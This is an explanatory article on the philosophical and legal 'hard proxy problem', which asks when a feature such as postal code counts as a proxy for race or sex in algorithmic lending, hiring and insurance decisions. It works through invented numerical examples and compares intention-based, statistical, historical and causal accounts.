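# The hard proxy problem: when a feature used in a decision is about the attribute it stands in for

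## What the hard proxy problem asks

A lender that uses a statistical model to decide who gets a loan can leave race out of the data, and nobody at the lender need know any applicant's race. The model may still use postal codes. In many cities people of different races live in different neighbourhoods, so a model that marks down certain postal codes may reject Black and Latino applicants far more often than white ones. People who object to such a model often say that postal code is a "proxy" for race. The hard proxy problem, as the philosopher Gabbrielle M. Johnson calls it, is the question of what makes that true.

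The legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, labels the parts of such a case with three letters. P is the proxy, or the feature that people suspect of being one: a piece of information that goes into a decision and stands in for some other attribute. S is the protected attribute, such as race or sex, whose use in decisions law or morality restricts. T is the target, the outcome that the decision-maker wants to predict. In the loan case P is postal code, S is race and T is repayment. (A proxy in this sense is not a measurable target that goes wrong once people optimize for it, which is the subject of John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*.)

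### Why deleting race does not help

An example with invented numbers shows why the obvious remedy fails. Suppose a lender has records on 1,000 white and 1,000 Black borrowers, and that 90% of the white borrowers and 80% of the Black borrowers repaid. The city has two postal codes, North and South. 900 of the white borrowers and 100 of the Black borrowers live in the North, and the other 100 white and 900 Black borrowers live in the South. Within each racial group, people in the North and South repaid at the same rate.

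A model with a race field would predict 90% repayment for white applicants and 80% for Black applicants. Suppose the lender deletes that field, leaving the model with only postal codes. In the North, 890 of 1,000 borrowers repaid (810 white and 80 Black), and in the South, 810 of 1,000 did (90 white and 720 Black). The model therefore predicts 89% repayment in the North and 81% in the South, a gap of eight points instead of ten. If the lender refuses everyone whose predicted repayment is below 85%, and the next applicants resemble these borrowers, it refuses everyone in the South, which means 900 of every 1,000 Black applicants and 100 of every 1,000 white applicants.

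Suppose that the lender then deletes postal codes as well, but four in five white borrowers shop at one supermarket chain and four in five Black borrowers at another. The predictions grouped by supermarket are 88% and 82%, still on opposite sides of the cut-off. Adding a second feature of the same strength, such as phone company, makes up for the information the lender deleted. If the two features are independent within each racial group, then when they indicate the same race, they are correct 94% of the time, more often than postal code was.

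This can happen without anyone wanting to discriminate. As Hellman points out, a learning system has no motives. Someone trains it to predict T, and training picks out whatever helps. If S predicts T and P tracks S, P will predict T too. The legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst use the term "redundant encodings" for the many places in ordinary data where membership of a protected group shows up again. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* quotes them on a bank case much like this one.

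The example is simpler than real lending because its postal codes predict repayment only through their link to race. Real postal codes also reflect wealth and income, as Hellman notes, and both of those predict repayment. A lender that stops using postal codes therefore loses some accuracy that has nothing to do with race.

Johnson's *Algorithmic Bias* (2021), published in *Synthese*, describes this difficulty as "the Proxy Problem". She starts with k-nearest neighbours, a very simple learning program. A programmer gives it labelled examples, and it stores each one as a point positioned by its features. To classify something new, it finds the k closest points and assigns the majority label. Johnson's first example sorts skis from snowboards by length and width. If k is 5 and a new object's nearest neighbours are four snowboards and one ski, the program labels it a snowboard. Her second example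 uses people's ages and labels for whether they are good with computers. If most of the older people in the data are labelled "bad", the program will give the next older person the same label, even though its code contains no rule about older people.

Sloppy sampling or prejudiced labelling could produce such data, and better practice could then repair it. Johnson is more interested in cases where the sampling and labels are fine and the data reflect a society that discriminates. She argues that some human biases work the same way, affecting how a person judges others even though the person nowhere represents the stereotype. Filtering out every explicit reference to race will not remove such a bias, because postal codes can stand in for race with similar effects. Discouraging reliance on the proxies risks making the judgements less accurate. Johnson concludes that the problem has no purely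 algorithmic solution, and that solving it also requires looking at the social patterns behind the program's data.

### The practical problem and the hard one

The practical proxy problem, which lenders face every day, is how to stop a system from using proxies for protected attributes. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), who works for the lender Upstart, cites research in which practitioners described green, yellow and red lists of variables and complained that regulators had given them no concrete metrics. Sharma proposes examining how much each feature reveals about group membership. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) call this "proxy capacity" and propose a separate test for proxy use, since a model may contain a feature that would reveal race without using it for that purpose.

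Sharma's test searches a feature for the range of values in which members of a group cluster most heavily, and measures the strength of the evidence there by Bayes' rule:

posterior odds of membership = Bayes factor × prior odds of membership

In the invented city half of all borrowers are Black, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. Among borrowers in the South, the odds are 9 to 1. Living in the South therefore has a Bayes factor of 9, and shopping at the second supermarket has one of 4. Sharma prefers this measure to a flat rule such as "flag any feature that makes membership 95% certain", because the Bayes factor a feature needs to meet the flat rule depends heavily on the group's size. It is 19 for a group that makes up half the population and about 614 for a group that makes up 3%, which few features will reach.

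Sharma leaves each organization to decide whether a value of 9, or of 4, is enough to make postal code a proxy, and suggests setting the threshold by comparison with features that people have already reviewed and accepted. Sharma's example is credit scores, which clearly differ between demographic groups but which the industry treats as posing no risk of disparate treatment. This may be sensible advice for a compliance department, but it means that somebody has decided which features are acceptable before the measuring starts, and on grounds other than the measurement.

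The hard proxy problem is to explain what makes a feature a proxy for a protected attribute. In Hellman's example, whether someone attended Wellesley, a women's college, is useful to a model. Attendance could be a proxy for sex, or it could be a fact about a person's education that happens to be true almost only of women. More data on Wellesley graduates would not obviously settle which it is. Engineers need an answer because they cannot tell whether they have removed the proxies from a system until they know what counts as a proxy.

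Hellman sets up the question by distinguishing between acting toward a person on the basis of S itself, a neutral trait, or a proxy for S. The third is a separate category only if P differs from both S and a neutral trait. If P were part of what S consists in, acting on P would be acting on S. And if P were no different from any neutral trait, there would be no reason to call it a proxy. Hellman allows that the category may be empty, in which case the answer to "when is P a proxy for S?" would be "never".

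### What the law makes of it

A decision based on a proxy does not fit comfortably into either of the two main categories of American discrimination law. The first, disparate treatment, means treating people differently on the basis of a protected attribute, as when a lender refuses an applicant because she is Black. Other legal systems call this direct discrimination, and it carries a heavy burden of justification. The second, disparate impact, occurs when a practice that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group. In the traditional account, which *Consumer Laws and Regulations* gives for credit, a lender can defend such a practice by showing that it serves a legitimate business need and that no less harmful practice would serve that need as well.

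A model that uses postal codes appears to belong in the second category. But if postal code counts as a proxy for race, there is an argument for moving the model to the first category, where far fewer excuses are available.

Even more has depended on it in American credit law since 2026. On April 22 of that year the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, published a rule, effective July 21, that removes disparate impact from the regulation implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Neutral criteria now fall under the regulation only if they "function as proxies for protected characteristics designed or applied with the intention" of favouring or disfavouring people by those characteristics (quoted in the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026). Disparate impact claims survive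 under the Fair Housing Act (Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026), so the change matters most for credit cards, car loans and other borrowing not secured by a home. The National Urban League and another organization sued over the rule on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them.

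A credit card company whose model penalizes postal codes in mostly Black neighbourhoods does not violate the current regulation, as long as nobody designed or applied the model for that purpose. The Bureau has in effect written one answer to the hard proxy problem into the regulation, at least for the proxies it will pursue.

### Two senses of "intentional"

Johnson rejects that answer with a pun in the title of her main paper on the subject, "The hard proxy problem: proxies aren't intentional; they're intentional". The first "intentional" has its everyday meaning, "deliberate". Shepherd (2017), in *Skilled Action and the Double Life of Intention*, describes an intention as a mental state of commitment to a plan of action. A lender who picked postal codes in order to keep Black applicants out would have such an intention.

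The second "intentional" is a technical term in philosophy. It comes from "intentionality", the property of being about something, which is unrelated to purpose. A map of Lisbon has intentionality because it is about Lisbon, while the table it lies on is not about anything. Someone who glances out of the window and comes to believe that it is raining has a belief about the weather, but did not form it on purpose. Johnson's subtitle therefore means that a proxy need not be anyone's deliberate choice but can still be about the attribute it stands in for.

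Understanding what the second claim commits her to requires a few more terms from the philosophy of mind and language. The content of a representation is what it is about and how it presents it. The word "widow" applies to certain women and presents them as having outlived a spouse. Another word might apply to exactly the same women but present them differently.

Misrepresentation occurs when a representation is wrong about the thing it represents. A man who believes that his bank closes at six, when it closes at five, is mistaken, but his belief is still about his bank. Correlations have exceptions, but these are not mistakes. Dark clouds often come before rain, for example, but they do not misrepresent the weather on a day when no rain falls. The invented lender refused 100 white applicants because they lived in the South. If postal code merely correlates with race, these applicants are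 exceptions to the correlation, but if it is about race, there may be room to say that the model misrepresented their race.

Externalism about content, or anti-individualism, is the view that what a representation is about depends partly on the surroundings and history of whoever has it. In the standard illustration, the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical make-up, which he abbreviated as XYZ. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the relevant chemistry, an Earth woman and her double could have had all the same thoughts and images when they said "water". Putnam held that her word was nonetheless about H2O and her double's about XYZ. Nothing inside their heads accounts for the difference, so it has to come from the liquid each had lived with.

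Externalism is attractive in the case of postal codes because a column of five-digit numbers looks the same whatever the history of the streets it refers to. If externalism is right, an engineer who inspected every number and every line of code in a lender's model might still be unable to tell what the postal codes in it are about.

It is unclear whether any of these ideas applies to a column in a spreadsheet, and philosophers do not agree on how intentionality works even in people. In *Is Intentionality a Relation*, Bourget and Mendelovici (2024) list as an open difficulty how intentionality connects us to the world, if it does so at all. Johnson's account of proxies borrows from this unsettled field, so some of the field's open problems may also be problems for her account.

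### How the question arose, and three kinds of answer

Johnson was working on the second problem before her paper on the first appeared in a 2021 journal volume. Her curriculum vitae (Johnson 2026) lists 21 talks titled "Proxies Aren't Intentional, They're Intentional", from a New York University event called "Intentionality in AI" in February 2020 to a talk at the University of Michigan in March 2025. Her paper on the second problem came out in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025.

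Johnson seems to have grown more skeptical of correlation's importance to proxies. The 2021 paper introduces proxy attributes roughly as a computer scientist would, as seemingly innocuous attributes that correlate with socially sensitive ones. The 2025 paper, as Hellman quotes it, calls the focus on statistical correlation "a red herring". This need not be a contradiction, since the earlier paper did not set out to define a proxy. But it left unexplained in what sense a program decides by race at all if it can carry a bias without representing race anywhere. In the abstract of a Hong Kong talk, *The Hard Proxy Problem*, Johnson (2024) treats this as a question to settle before anyone tries to build ethical algorithms. She sees two ways an algorithm might reason with proxies. Either the proxies are themselves about the protected group, or the algorithm explicitly represents the protected attribute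 and so, she thinks, discriminates in the ordinary way.

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, also observed that nearly everyone condemns proxy discrimination, which makes it easy to miss that they disagree about what it is. Hellman sorts the existing answers into three groups.

On the statistical account, P is a proxy for S because of correlations among P, S and T. In the best-known version, by Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz (2020), P's power to predict T must come entirely from its correlation with S. On the historical account, which includes Johnson's theory, P is a proxy for S because past discrimination explains whom P picks out. On the intention account, which Hellman finds in American constitutional law, P is a proxy for S only if someone chose P in order to select by S.

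## The veterans' preference: does a proxy need a deliberate choice?

The clearest source for the intention account is *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a U.S. Supreme Court case about civil service jobs. Helen Feeney worked for Massachusetts for twelve years and passed several competitive examinations for better posts. Each time, she ranked below male veterans who had scored lower than she had. State law required officials to consider every qualified veteran ahead of every qualified nonveteran, and veterans kept this advantage for life. The law covered "any person, male or female, including a nurse" who had an honourable discharge and at least 90 days of active service, one of them in wartime.

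Few women could meet that condition, because the armed forces barred them from most positions. Nationally, 97.7% of veterans in 1979 were men, according to a federal report that Hellman cites. In Massachusetts, fewer than 2% of veterans were women, according to the encyclopedia entry *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney*. Feeney sued under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because the main federal statute on job discrimination exempts veterans' preferences.

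A three-judge federal court ruled for her twice. It accepted that legislators had not passed the law to harm women, but in its second ruling it found the harm too inevitable to count as "unintended". The Supreme Court reversed, 7–2. The majority conceded that the legislators had acted voluntarily and could foresee the law's effect on women, but held that a "discriminatory purpose" requires more than foresight. The decision-maker must have chosen or reaffirmed the policy at least partly "because of," and not merely "in spite of," its adverse effects on a group.

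One way to apply this test is to ask whether the decision-makers would have made the same choice without the effect. If half of all veterans had been women, Massachusetts would presumably still have wanted to reward military service. On that assumption, the legislators accepted the harm to women but did not seek it.

The majority supported its conclusion by pointing to the number of men the law also disadvantaged. In an invented population of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, suppose 400 men and 8 women are veterans. Men make up 98% of the veterans, so being a veteran is excellent evidence of being a man, with a Bayes factor of 50. But 600 of the 1,592 nonveterans are also men, so not being a veteran is only weak evidence of being a woman, with a Bayes factor of about 1.7. A legislator who cared only about keeping women out of good jobs would be unlikely to choose a rule that held back most men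 as well.

Feeney also argued that the preference was "inherently nonneutral" because federal military policy reserved veteran status mainly for men. This argument is close to the historical account of proxies. The majority rejected it because the military was responsible for the discrimination behind the correlation, and the Court had to decide what Massachusetts had been trying to do.

### What the intention account explains

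The Court was deciding whether a law discriminated, and Hellman drew a theory of proxies from the ruling. In her theory, veteran status is a proxy for sex only if someone selected it because of its correlation with sex. The Massachusetts legislature did not select it for that reason, so by her account its preference involved no proxy, however few women benefited.

The account works best for pretexts. In 1910 Oklahoma introduced a literacy test for voters but exempted anyone who had been entitled to vote on January 1, 1866, and their descendants. Hardly any Black Oklahomans qualified, because the Fifteenth Amendment, which prohibits racial restrictions on voting, wasn't ratified until 1870. The Supreme Court struck down this "grandfather clause" in 1915. Nobody had a good reason to use that date except to sort people by race. If the clause had let in many Black voters, its drafters would have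 chosen a different date.

The intention account also offers a simple explanation of how a proxy could be about something. A knot in a handkerchief can be about a dentist's appointment because someone tied it as a reminder. In the same way, a date in a voting law can be about race because the people who wrote it were thinking about race. On this view, a proxy is about something only because someone acted deliberately, which connects the two senses of "intentional" in Johnson's title, deliberate and about something.

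Legislators seldom announce such purposes, but courts can infer them. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), which Open Casebook reproduces, the Supreme Court allowed judges to infer a discriminatory purpose from all the relevant facts, including a law's heavier burden on one race. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* describes a bank whose model predicts more defaults among divorced people. The bank may not legally base its lending on marital status, but it could consider changes of surname and the number of joint bank accounts, as long as it did not do so in order to turn away divorced applicants. The more strongly a feature correlates with divorce, and the less it contributes to any lawful goal, the harder it is to believe that the bank chose it innocently. The correlation here is evidence that the feature is a proxy, but does not by itself make it one.

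A government can require intention before it punishes anyone without accepting the intention account's stronger claim that there is no proxy at all without the intention. In a July 2025 memorandum that Hellman quotes, Attorney General Pam Bondi warned recipients of federal funds about proxies in nearly the same words as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2026 lending rule. Read literally, both texts set two conditions: a criterion must function as a proxy, and someone must have designed or applied it with the forbidden intention. That implies that a criterion could function as a proxy even if nobody intended it to.

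### Two readings of "because"

The Court's test depends on the word "because", which the philosopher Lily Hu reads in two ways. Hellman applies Hu's distinction to a common definition of discrimination, under which A discriminates against B by treating B worse than others because B has, or A believes B has, a feature the others lack. On the reasons view, "because" refers to A's own reasons, meaning what A took to count for or against B. On the causes view, it refers to whatever caused the worse treatment, including influences A was unaware of.

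Hellman illustrates the difference with an employer, Jack, who is choosing between two candidates for a job. Jane is white and Jamal is Black. Jack consciously rejects race as a factor, but without his realizing it, Jamal's race leads him to see Jamal as less qualified, and he hires Jane. On the reasons view, Jack did not discriminate by race, because his reason was Jamal's supposed lack of qualifications. On the causes view, he did, because Jamal's race lowered his opinion of the application.

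There is no proxy in this example, since race affects Jack's judgement directly. But suppose Jack marks down everyone who attended Jamal's college because he sincerely thinks its standards are low, and he thinks so only because most of its students are Black. On the reasons view, the college is not a proxy for race, because Jack never chose it as a way to select by race. On the causes view, it may well be one, because the students' race made Jack count the college against Jamal.

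Hellman shows that the choice of view limits the possible accounts of proxies, at least if a proxy is a feature that people should treat as if it were the protected attribute. The reasons view is compatible only with the intention account. The causes view is compatible with the intention account, since a person's intention is one of the causes of what they do, and also with the statistical and historical accounts. Anyone who thinks a lender can use postal code as a proxy for race by accident therefore needs something like the causes view, but that view alone does not settle what makes postal code a proxy.

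The causes view also has difficulties. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* that if race caused a person's worse treatment, it must be possible to separate race from the person's other attributes well enough to isolate its effect. In the invented city, the lender refuses a Black applicant from the South. If she had been white and had lived at the same address, the lender would still have refused her, which suggests that her race made no difference. But nine in ten white people in the city live in the North, so if she had been white, she would probably have lived there and received the loan. Someone has to decide which comparison is right, because the lender's data don't determine it.

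In *Sex Discrimination, Normativity, and Begging the Causal Question* (2025; abstract on PhilPeople), Hu argues that efforts to settle whether sex caused an outcome end up assuming the answer. Her argument does not save the reasons view, which still clears Jack, but it does mean that rejecting the intention account has a drawback.

### Johnson's objection

Johnson thinks the intention account requires too much of people who use proxies. In an abstract printed in York University's *Cognitive Science Speaker Series talk examines 'The Proxy Problem' in machine learning*, she opposes theories of proxy discrimination that rely on "overly intellectual views" of agents' intentions. In philosophy, to over-intellectualize an activity is to explain it by more sophisticated thinking than it requires.

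On the intention account, a person who uses P as a proxy for S must have the concept of S, believe that P goes with S, want to sort people by S, and choose P as the means. Oklahoma's legislators did all of this, while Jack, in the version with the college, did only a little of it. The biases that Johnson described in her 2021 paper can arise without such a plan.

A defender of the account can reply that Jack is biased but does not use a proxy, and that calling his case proxy use assumes what Johnson needs to prove. This reply has some force, because the meaning of "proxy" is not fixed enough to make Jack's case an obvious example.

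Inherited rules are harder for the defender. Suppose a bank manager in 1950 told his clerks to refuse applicants from certain streets because he wanted no Black customers. He retired without explaining himself, and his successors still apply the list, thinking it has something to do with flooding. If the intention must belong to the people now making the decisions, the streets stopped being a proxy for race when the manager left, even though the bank kept refusing the same applicants under the same rule. It seems more natural to say that his successors are using a proxy without knowing it.

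The defender could say the manager's intention counts for as long as the list survives. That handles the case, but it makes the streets a proxy because of something that happened in 1950, whatever anyone at the bank intends today. Now suppose the bank trains a model on its past decisions, and the model learns to refuse applicants from the same streets, though nobody selected those streets for it. To count them as a proxy there, the defender has to trace the model's behaviour back through the data to the manager, which makes the theory hard to distinguish from a historical one.

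### Almost no proxies in machine learning

Most models are not built by someone who intends to discriminate. Hellman concludes that on the intention account there would be "no (or almost no) proxies" in machine learning, except where someone deliberately directs a program to use a neutral feature against a protected group.

People make several choices in building a lending model. Someone decides that it should predict repayment, and someone assembles the data, usually including every column that might help. Neither choice has to involve race. The training algorithm, rather than a person, then sets how much each feature counts. Finally, someone approves the model, perhaps after an audit has shown that it rejects far more Black applicants than white ones. Under the Court's test, an executive who approves the model for its accuracy acts "in spite of" that result, while one who approves it because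 she likes the result has "reaffirmed" it in the forbidden way. The two executives could approve identical models that reject the same applicants, but on the intention account only the second executive's model would contain a proxy.

The intention account conflicts with how people who study these systems use the word "proxy". *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* reports that scholars and advocates consistently argue that algorithms with no access to race can discriminate through "proxies for race", such as postal code, income or past arrests. If the intention account is right, nearly all of these scholars and advocates are misusing the word.

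Hellman mentions, but does not pursue, the possibility that some of what a learning system does is similar enough to acting for a reason to count as a deliberate choice. In the invented city, postal code predicts repayment only through its link to race, so training gives weight to postal code because of that link. This wording resembles the Court's, but here "because" describes only a cause. Race appears nowhere in the program's data, and nothing in the program treats it as counting for or against anyone. A defender who accepted this as a deliberate choice would be giving up the reasons view and, with it, the intention account.

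### Could disparate impact do the work?

The defender's better reply is that such models belong under disparate impact, where a lender may still have to justify the harm but faces a lighter burden. This reserves the heaviest burden for people with the worst motives and avoids treating every feature that correlates with race as if it were race.

But disparate impact law is not always available. *Washington v. Davis* held that a neutral law does not violate the equal protection guarantee merely because it affects one race more heavily, and Feeney could not rely on the job discrimination statute. Since July 2026, the main federal regulation on discrimination in credit has not recognized disparate impact either. A defender can fairly say that these objections apply to the law, not the theory, and that legislators can fill the gaps.

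Filling them would still leave something unexplained. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) points out that a check for disparate impact "does not establish cause", although cause matters to both the business-necessity defence and the choice of remedy. A second lender might refuse the same shares of Black and white applicants as the lender in the invented city, but use records of unpaid debts instead of postal codes. Both features help to predict repayment, yet many people would call postal code a proxy for race and hesitate to say the same of unpaid debts. Neither the intention account nor the disparity justifies that distinction, since neither lender meant to exclude anyone and the disparity is the same in both cases.

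A proxy may also produce hardly any disparity. In Hellman's example, a hiring model marks down graduates of Wellesley and Smith, both women's colleges. Suppose 10,000 women apply and only 20 attended either college. Even if the model rejects all 20, the share of women applicants who are hired falls by at most 0.2 percentage points, which is probably too little to support a disparate impact claim. If those 20 have a complaint of sex discrimination, it rests on the connection between attending a women's college and being a woman, and the number of women hired doesn't measure that connection.

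## The patients' Facebook group: is correlation enough?

Suppose a life insurer wants to know which applicants carry the gene for a serious disease, but the law forbids it to use genetic information. The insurer trains a model on records that contain none, and the model learns to charge more to anyone in a Facebook support group for people with the disease. Nobody at the insurer planned this, so membership is not a proxy on the intention account. Hellman, who presents this version of the case, thinks membership still feels like a proxy for the gene. The statistical account can explain why, because it depends only on the correlations among membership, genes and claims.

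Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, invented the case with a slightly different group. Theirs campaigns to make testing for BRCA variants, which are highly predictive of certain cancers, more available to African Americans. Its members need not be patients, but they are more likely than other people to have a family connection to those cancers. (American law is patchier than the example suggests. The federal ban on genetic discrimination binds health insurers and employers, while state rules for life insurers vary.)

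Charging these members more would probably hurt both people with the gene and African Americans. Prince and Schwarcz say that membership is nonetheless a proxy only for genes, because the model picked out the group for what membership reveals about genes. They call the harm to African Americans "merely fortuitous".

### Correlation on its own

A cruder account would make membership a proxy for both because it correlates with both. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, a survey of definitions, Tschantz notes that some writers use "proxy" for anything that correlates with a protected attribute. Tschantz's counterexample is a genetic test that predicts who will get sickle cell anaemia by detecting the sickle haemoglobin allele. The test result correlates with race because the allele is more common in some racial groups than in others. But it would be odd to call the result a proxy for race, because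 race has little to do with why the test works.

A correlation also depends on the population measured. Tschantz imagines a feature that has no correlation with race worldwide, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. If a company markets a hiring program worldwide but most of its users are in Atlanta, it is unclear which correlation matters. An auditor who can choose the population and which other features to hold fixed can link almost any feature to race. Tschantz calls this "proxy fishing".

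### Prince and Schwarcz's test

Prince and Schwarcz treat proxy discrimination as a special kind of disparate impact, in which the practice's usefulness to the decision-maker must derive "at least in part, from the very fact that it produces a disparate impact". One way to meet this condition is to intend the harm. In the mid-twentieth century, many American banks and insurers refused to serve Black neighbourhoods as a covert way of refusing Black customers, a practice known as redlining. The other way requires no bad motive. P can be useful because it reveals S, if S helps to predict what the decision-maker legitimately wants to know and no neutral data available to the model captures that information more directly.

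Prince and Schwarcz also describe a statistical check for the second kind of case, which is to give the model the protected attribute, S, and see whether P still helps to predict T. If it does not, P was useful only for what it revealed about S.

A hypothetical insurer has 10,000 customers, of whom 1,000 carry the gene. In a given period, 40% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers make a claim. The Facebook group has 590 members: 500 carriers and 90 relatives and friends who do not carry the gene.

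| Customers who claim | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 200 of 500 (40%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |
| Others | 9 of 90 (10%) | 891 of 8,910 (10%) |
| Everyone | 209 of 590 (35%) | 1,091 of 9,410 (12%) |

An insurer that can see only the bottom row has good reason to charge members about three times as much as non-members. But the rows above, which hold gene status fixed, show no gap between the two groups, so membership predicts claims only through its correlation with the gene.

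The table also shows which attribute stands in for the other. Among members, carriers claim at 40% and others at 10%, so the gene still predicts claims once the insurer accounts for membership. In the BRCA version, Prince and Schwarcz expect membership to predict claims just as well once the insurer accounts for race, at least if income and access to healthcare explain any racial differences in life expectancy. They therefore do not count membership as a proxy for race. The sickle cell test is not a proxy for race either, because the allele predicts the disease within every racial group.

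The check can fail when a proxy is perfect. If every carrier joined the group and nobody else did, membership and gene status would be identical in the data. Tschantz points out that ridge regression, a common statistical method, would then give each of them half the weight. An auditor could start with either one and conclude that it was a proxy for the other. To choose between these conclusions, the auditor would need to know something about genes and Facebook.

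### Two postal codes

Hellman states the definition more strictly than its authors do, so that P is a proxy for S only if *all* of its power to predict T comes from its link with S. She then objects that this leaves out what she calls unintentional redlining, in which a bank's model isn't given race but relies on postal codes. Because postal codes also correlate with wealth and income, they would still predict repayment after the bank took race into account. Postal code therefore fails the strict test, although many people would call it a proxy for race here.

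In a second invented example, East and West are postal codes with 1,000 borrowers each, all of them Black or white. East is 80% Black and West is 20% Black. The default rate is 20% in East and 10% in West, and within each postal code it is the same for Black and white borrowers.

| Borrowers who default | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 160 of 800 (20%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| White | 40 of 200 (20%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
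| Everyone | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Among borrowers of the same race, those in East default twice as often as those in West, so postal code is not a proxy for race by the strict test. Across both postal codes, 18% of Black borrowers and 12% of white borrowers default, but the difference disappears within each postal code. If anything, race is a proxy for postal code.

A lender that refuses everyone in East turns away 80% of Black applicants and 20% of white ones. The lender in the earlier city of North and South did much the same, but there postal code was a proxy by the strict test, because repayment tracked race rather than address. A Black applicant refused in either city would find it hard to see why only one lender had used a proxy for her race.

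The looser wording, "at least in part", does not resolve the case of East and West, because none of postal code's usefulness there comes from race. It does make a difference in mixed cases. Suppose that in East 20% of Black and 15% of white borrowers default, and in West 15% and 10%. The overall rates are then 19% in East and 11% in West. That gap of eight points shrinks to five once race is fixed, so three of the points came from race. Postal code is still not a proxy on Hellman's reading, but it is one on Prince and Schwarcz's own wording. Hellman's bank may well be a mixed case of this kind, which would make it a counterexample to the strict test but not to the definition Prince and Schwarcz wrote. The original East and West case, where race contributes nothing, is a counterexample to both for anyone who thinks the lender there is using a proxy.

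The looser wording instead counts too many features as proxies. Prince and Schwarcz themselves think most features predict an outcome for several reasons at once. Women live longer than men partly because of differences in hormones and in habits such as smoking and drinking, and perhaps partly because caring for others raises self-esteem. If even a hundredth of the accuracy car insurers gain from credit records came from race, credit records would be a proxy for race, however much of the rest came from what they reveal about careful driving. Someone would have to decide how much of a feature's accuracy must come from an attribute before the feature counts as a proxy for it.

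### Definitions for auditors

Computer scientists want a definition they can apply to a particular program. In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), Anupam Datta and colleagues look for proxies among a program's own steps. They split the program into an intermediate calculation and the remaining code that uses its result. The program uses a proxy for S if some intermediate calculation is both closely associated with S and causally influences the program's output.

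In their examples, a bank serves four postal codes, two mostly white and two mostly Black. A program that offers loans only in the two mostly white ones contains a step that sorts applicants by race, and that step decides who gets a loan. A program that offers loans in one postal code of each kind also uses addresses, but no step in it tracks race. The hardest example is a bank that hides what it is doing by also making offers to people who have shown little interest in a loan and will probably decline. Race and loan offers then have no correlation overall, so checking the results would reveal nothing wrong, but inspecting the program would still reveal the step that sorts by race.

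The association has to hold in both directions, so that S predicts the proxy as well as the reverse. Tschantz illustrates this with a gym that has separate locker rooms for men and women. A locker number reveals the user's sex, but the user's sex reveals very little about the locker number. The proxy for sex is therefore the locker room, which a program can work out from the number. Datta and colleagues measure the association with this formula:

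association = 1 − [H(P given S) + H(S given P)] ÷ H(P and S)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and H(P given S) is the uncertainty about P that remains once S is known. The formula gives 0 if P and S are independent and 1 if each fully determines the other. It gives about 0.23 for the invented Facebook group and the gene, 0.16 for race in East and West, and 0.36 for race in North and South. Influence is how often the decision changes when one person's result at the intermediate step is swapped for that of another person chosen at random. For a lender that refuses everyone in East, the decision changes half the time.

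An auditor has to set a threshold for each number. With an association threshold of 0.2, the Facebook group counts as a proxy but the East–West divide does not, while with a threshold of 0.1 both count. The formula does not include the target T, so the score for the East–West divide would not change even if default depended entirely on race. By this definition, Tschantz's locker room would be a proxy for sex even in a program that used it only to predict which exit people leave by, where sex seems irrelevant.

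Datta and colleagues also proved that no definition based purely on what a program computes can meet four conditions that each look reasonable. Suppose a contrived program approves a loan when the applicant's recorded race differs from the race her postal code suggests. Changing the recorded race changes the answer, so the program uses race. Now suppose that postal codes reveal race perfectly, and a programmer replaces the recorded race with the race that the postal code suggests. The two always match, so the program refuses everyone and no input makes any difference. One condition requires that replacing an attribute with a perfect predictor of it not remove the proxy, but the others imply that a program whose inputs make no difference has no proxy. The researchers avoid this conflict by examining how the program is written, so one program can contain a proxy while another that gives every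 applicant the same answer does not.

Their method relies on people, whom they call a "normative judgment oracle", to decide whether each use of a proxy is objectionable. They note that American law does not treat hairstyles as proxies for race, even hairstyles that correlate closely with it.

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, start from a diagram of what causes what. They want to know what would happen to a prediction if someone stepped in and set P to a particular value. It is hard to make sense of an experiment that changes a person's race, but fairly easy to imagine changing the name or address on an application. In their notation, a predictor R is free of proxy discrimination if, for any two values p and p′ of the proxy,

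Pr(R | do(P = p)) = Pr(R | do(P = p′))

The word "do" means setting the value for everyone, whatever it would otherwise have been. The equation therefore holds only if the distribution of predictions stays the same whichever value is set.

Deleting the proxy from the data may not achieve this. Suppose living in East causes people to pay two more bills late each year, because the post there is slow, and a model adds three points of risk for each late bill. Moving someone to East then raises their score by six points, even if the model's input doesn't include an address. To cancel the effect, the model has to use the address and subtract six points for living in East. Race could still affect the score by other routes, which this definition permits.

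The definition applies only to features that someone has already labeled as proxies. Kilbertus and colleagues define a proxy as any effect of the protected attribute "that we choose to label as a proxy". They have in mind features that correlate clearly with the attribute and that, in their view, should not affect the prediction. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* argues that causal facts alone do not settle whether something counts as a signal for race, since the answer also depends on sociological and normative questions.

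They also prove that no test using only the observed data can determine in general whether a protected attribute affects a predictor by an unacceptable route. Some routes from the attribute to a decision may be acceptable. When a university admits fewer women because more women apply to competitive departments, for example, people may accept choice of department as an explanation. Such tests can fail because different causal arrangements can produce exactly the same data, so correlations among P, S and T may leave open how S came to matter.

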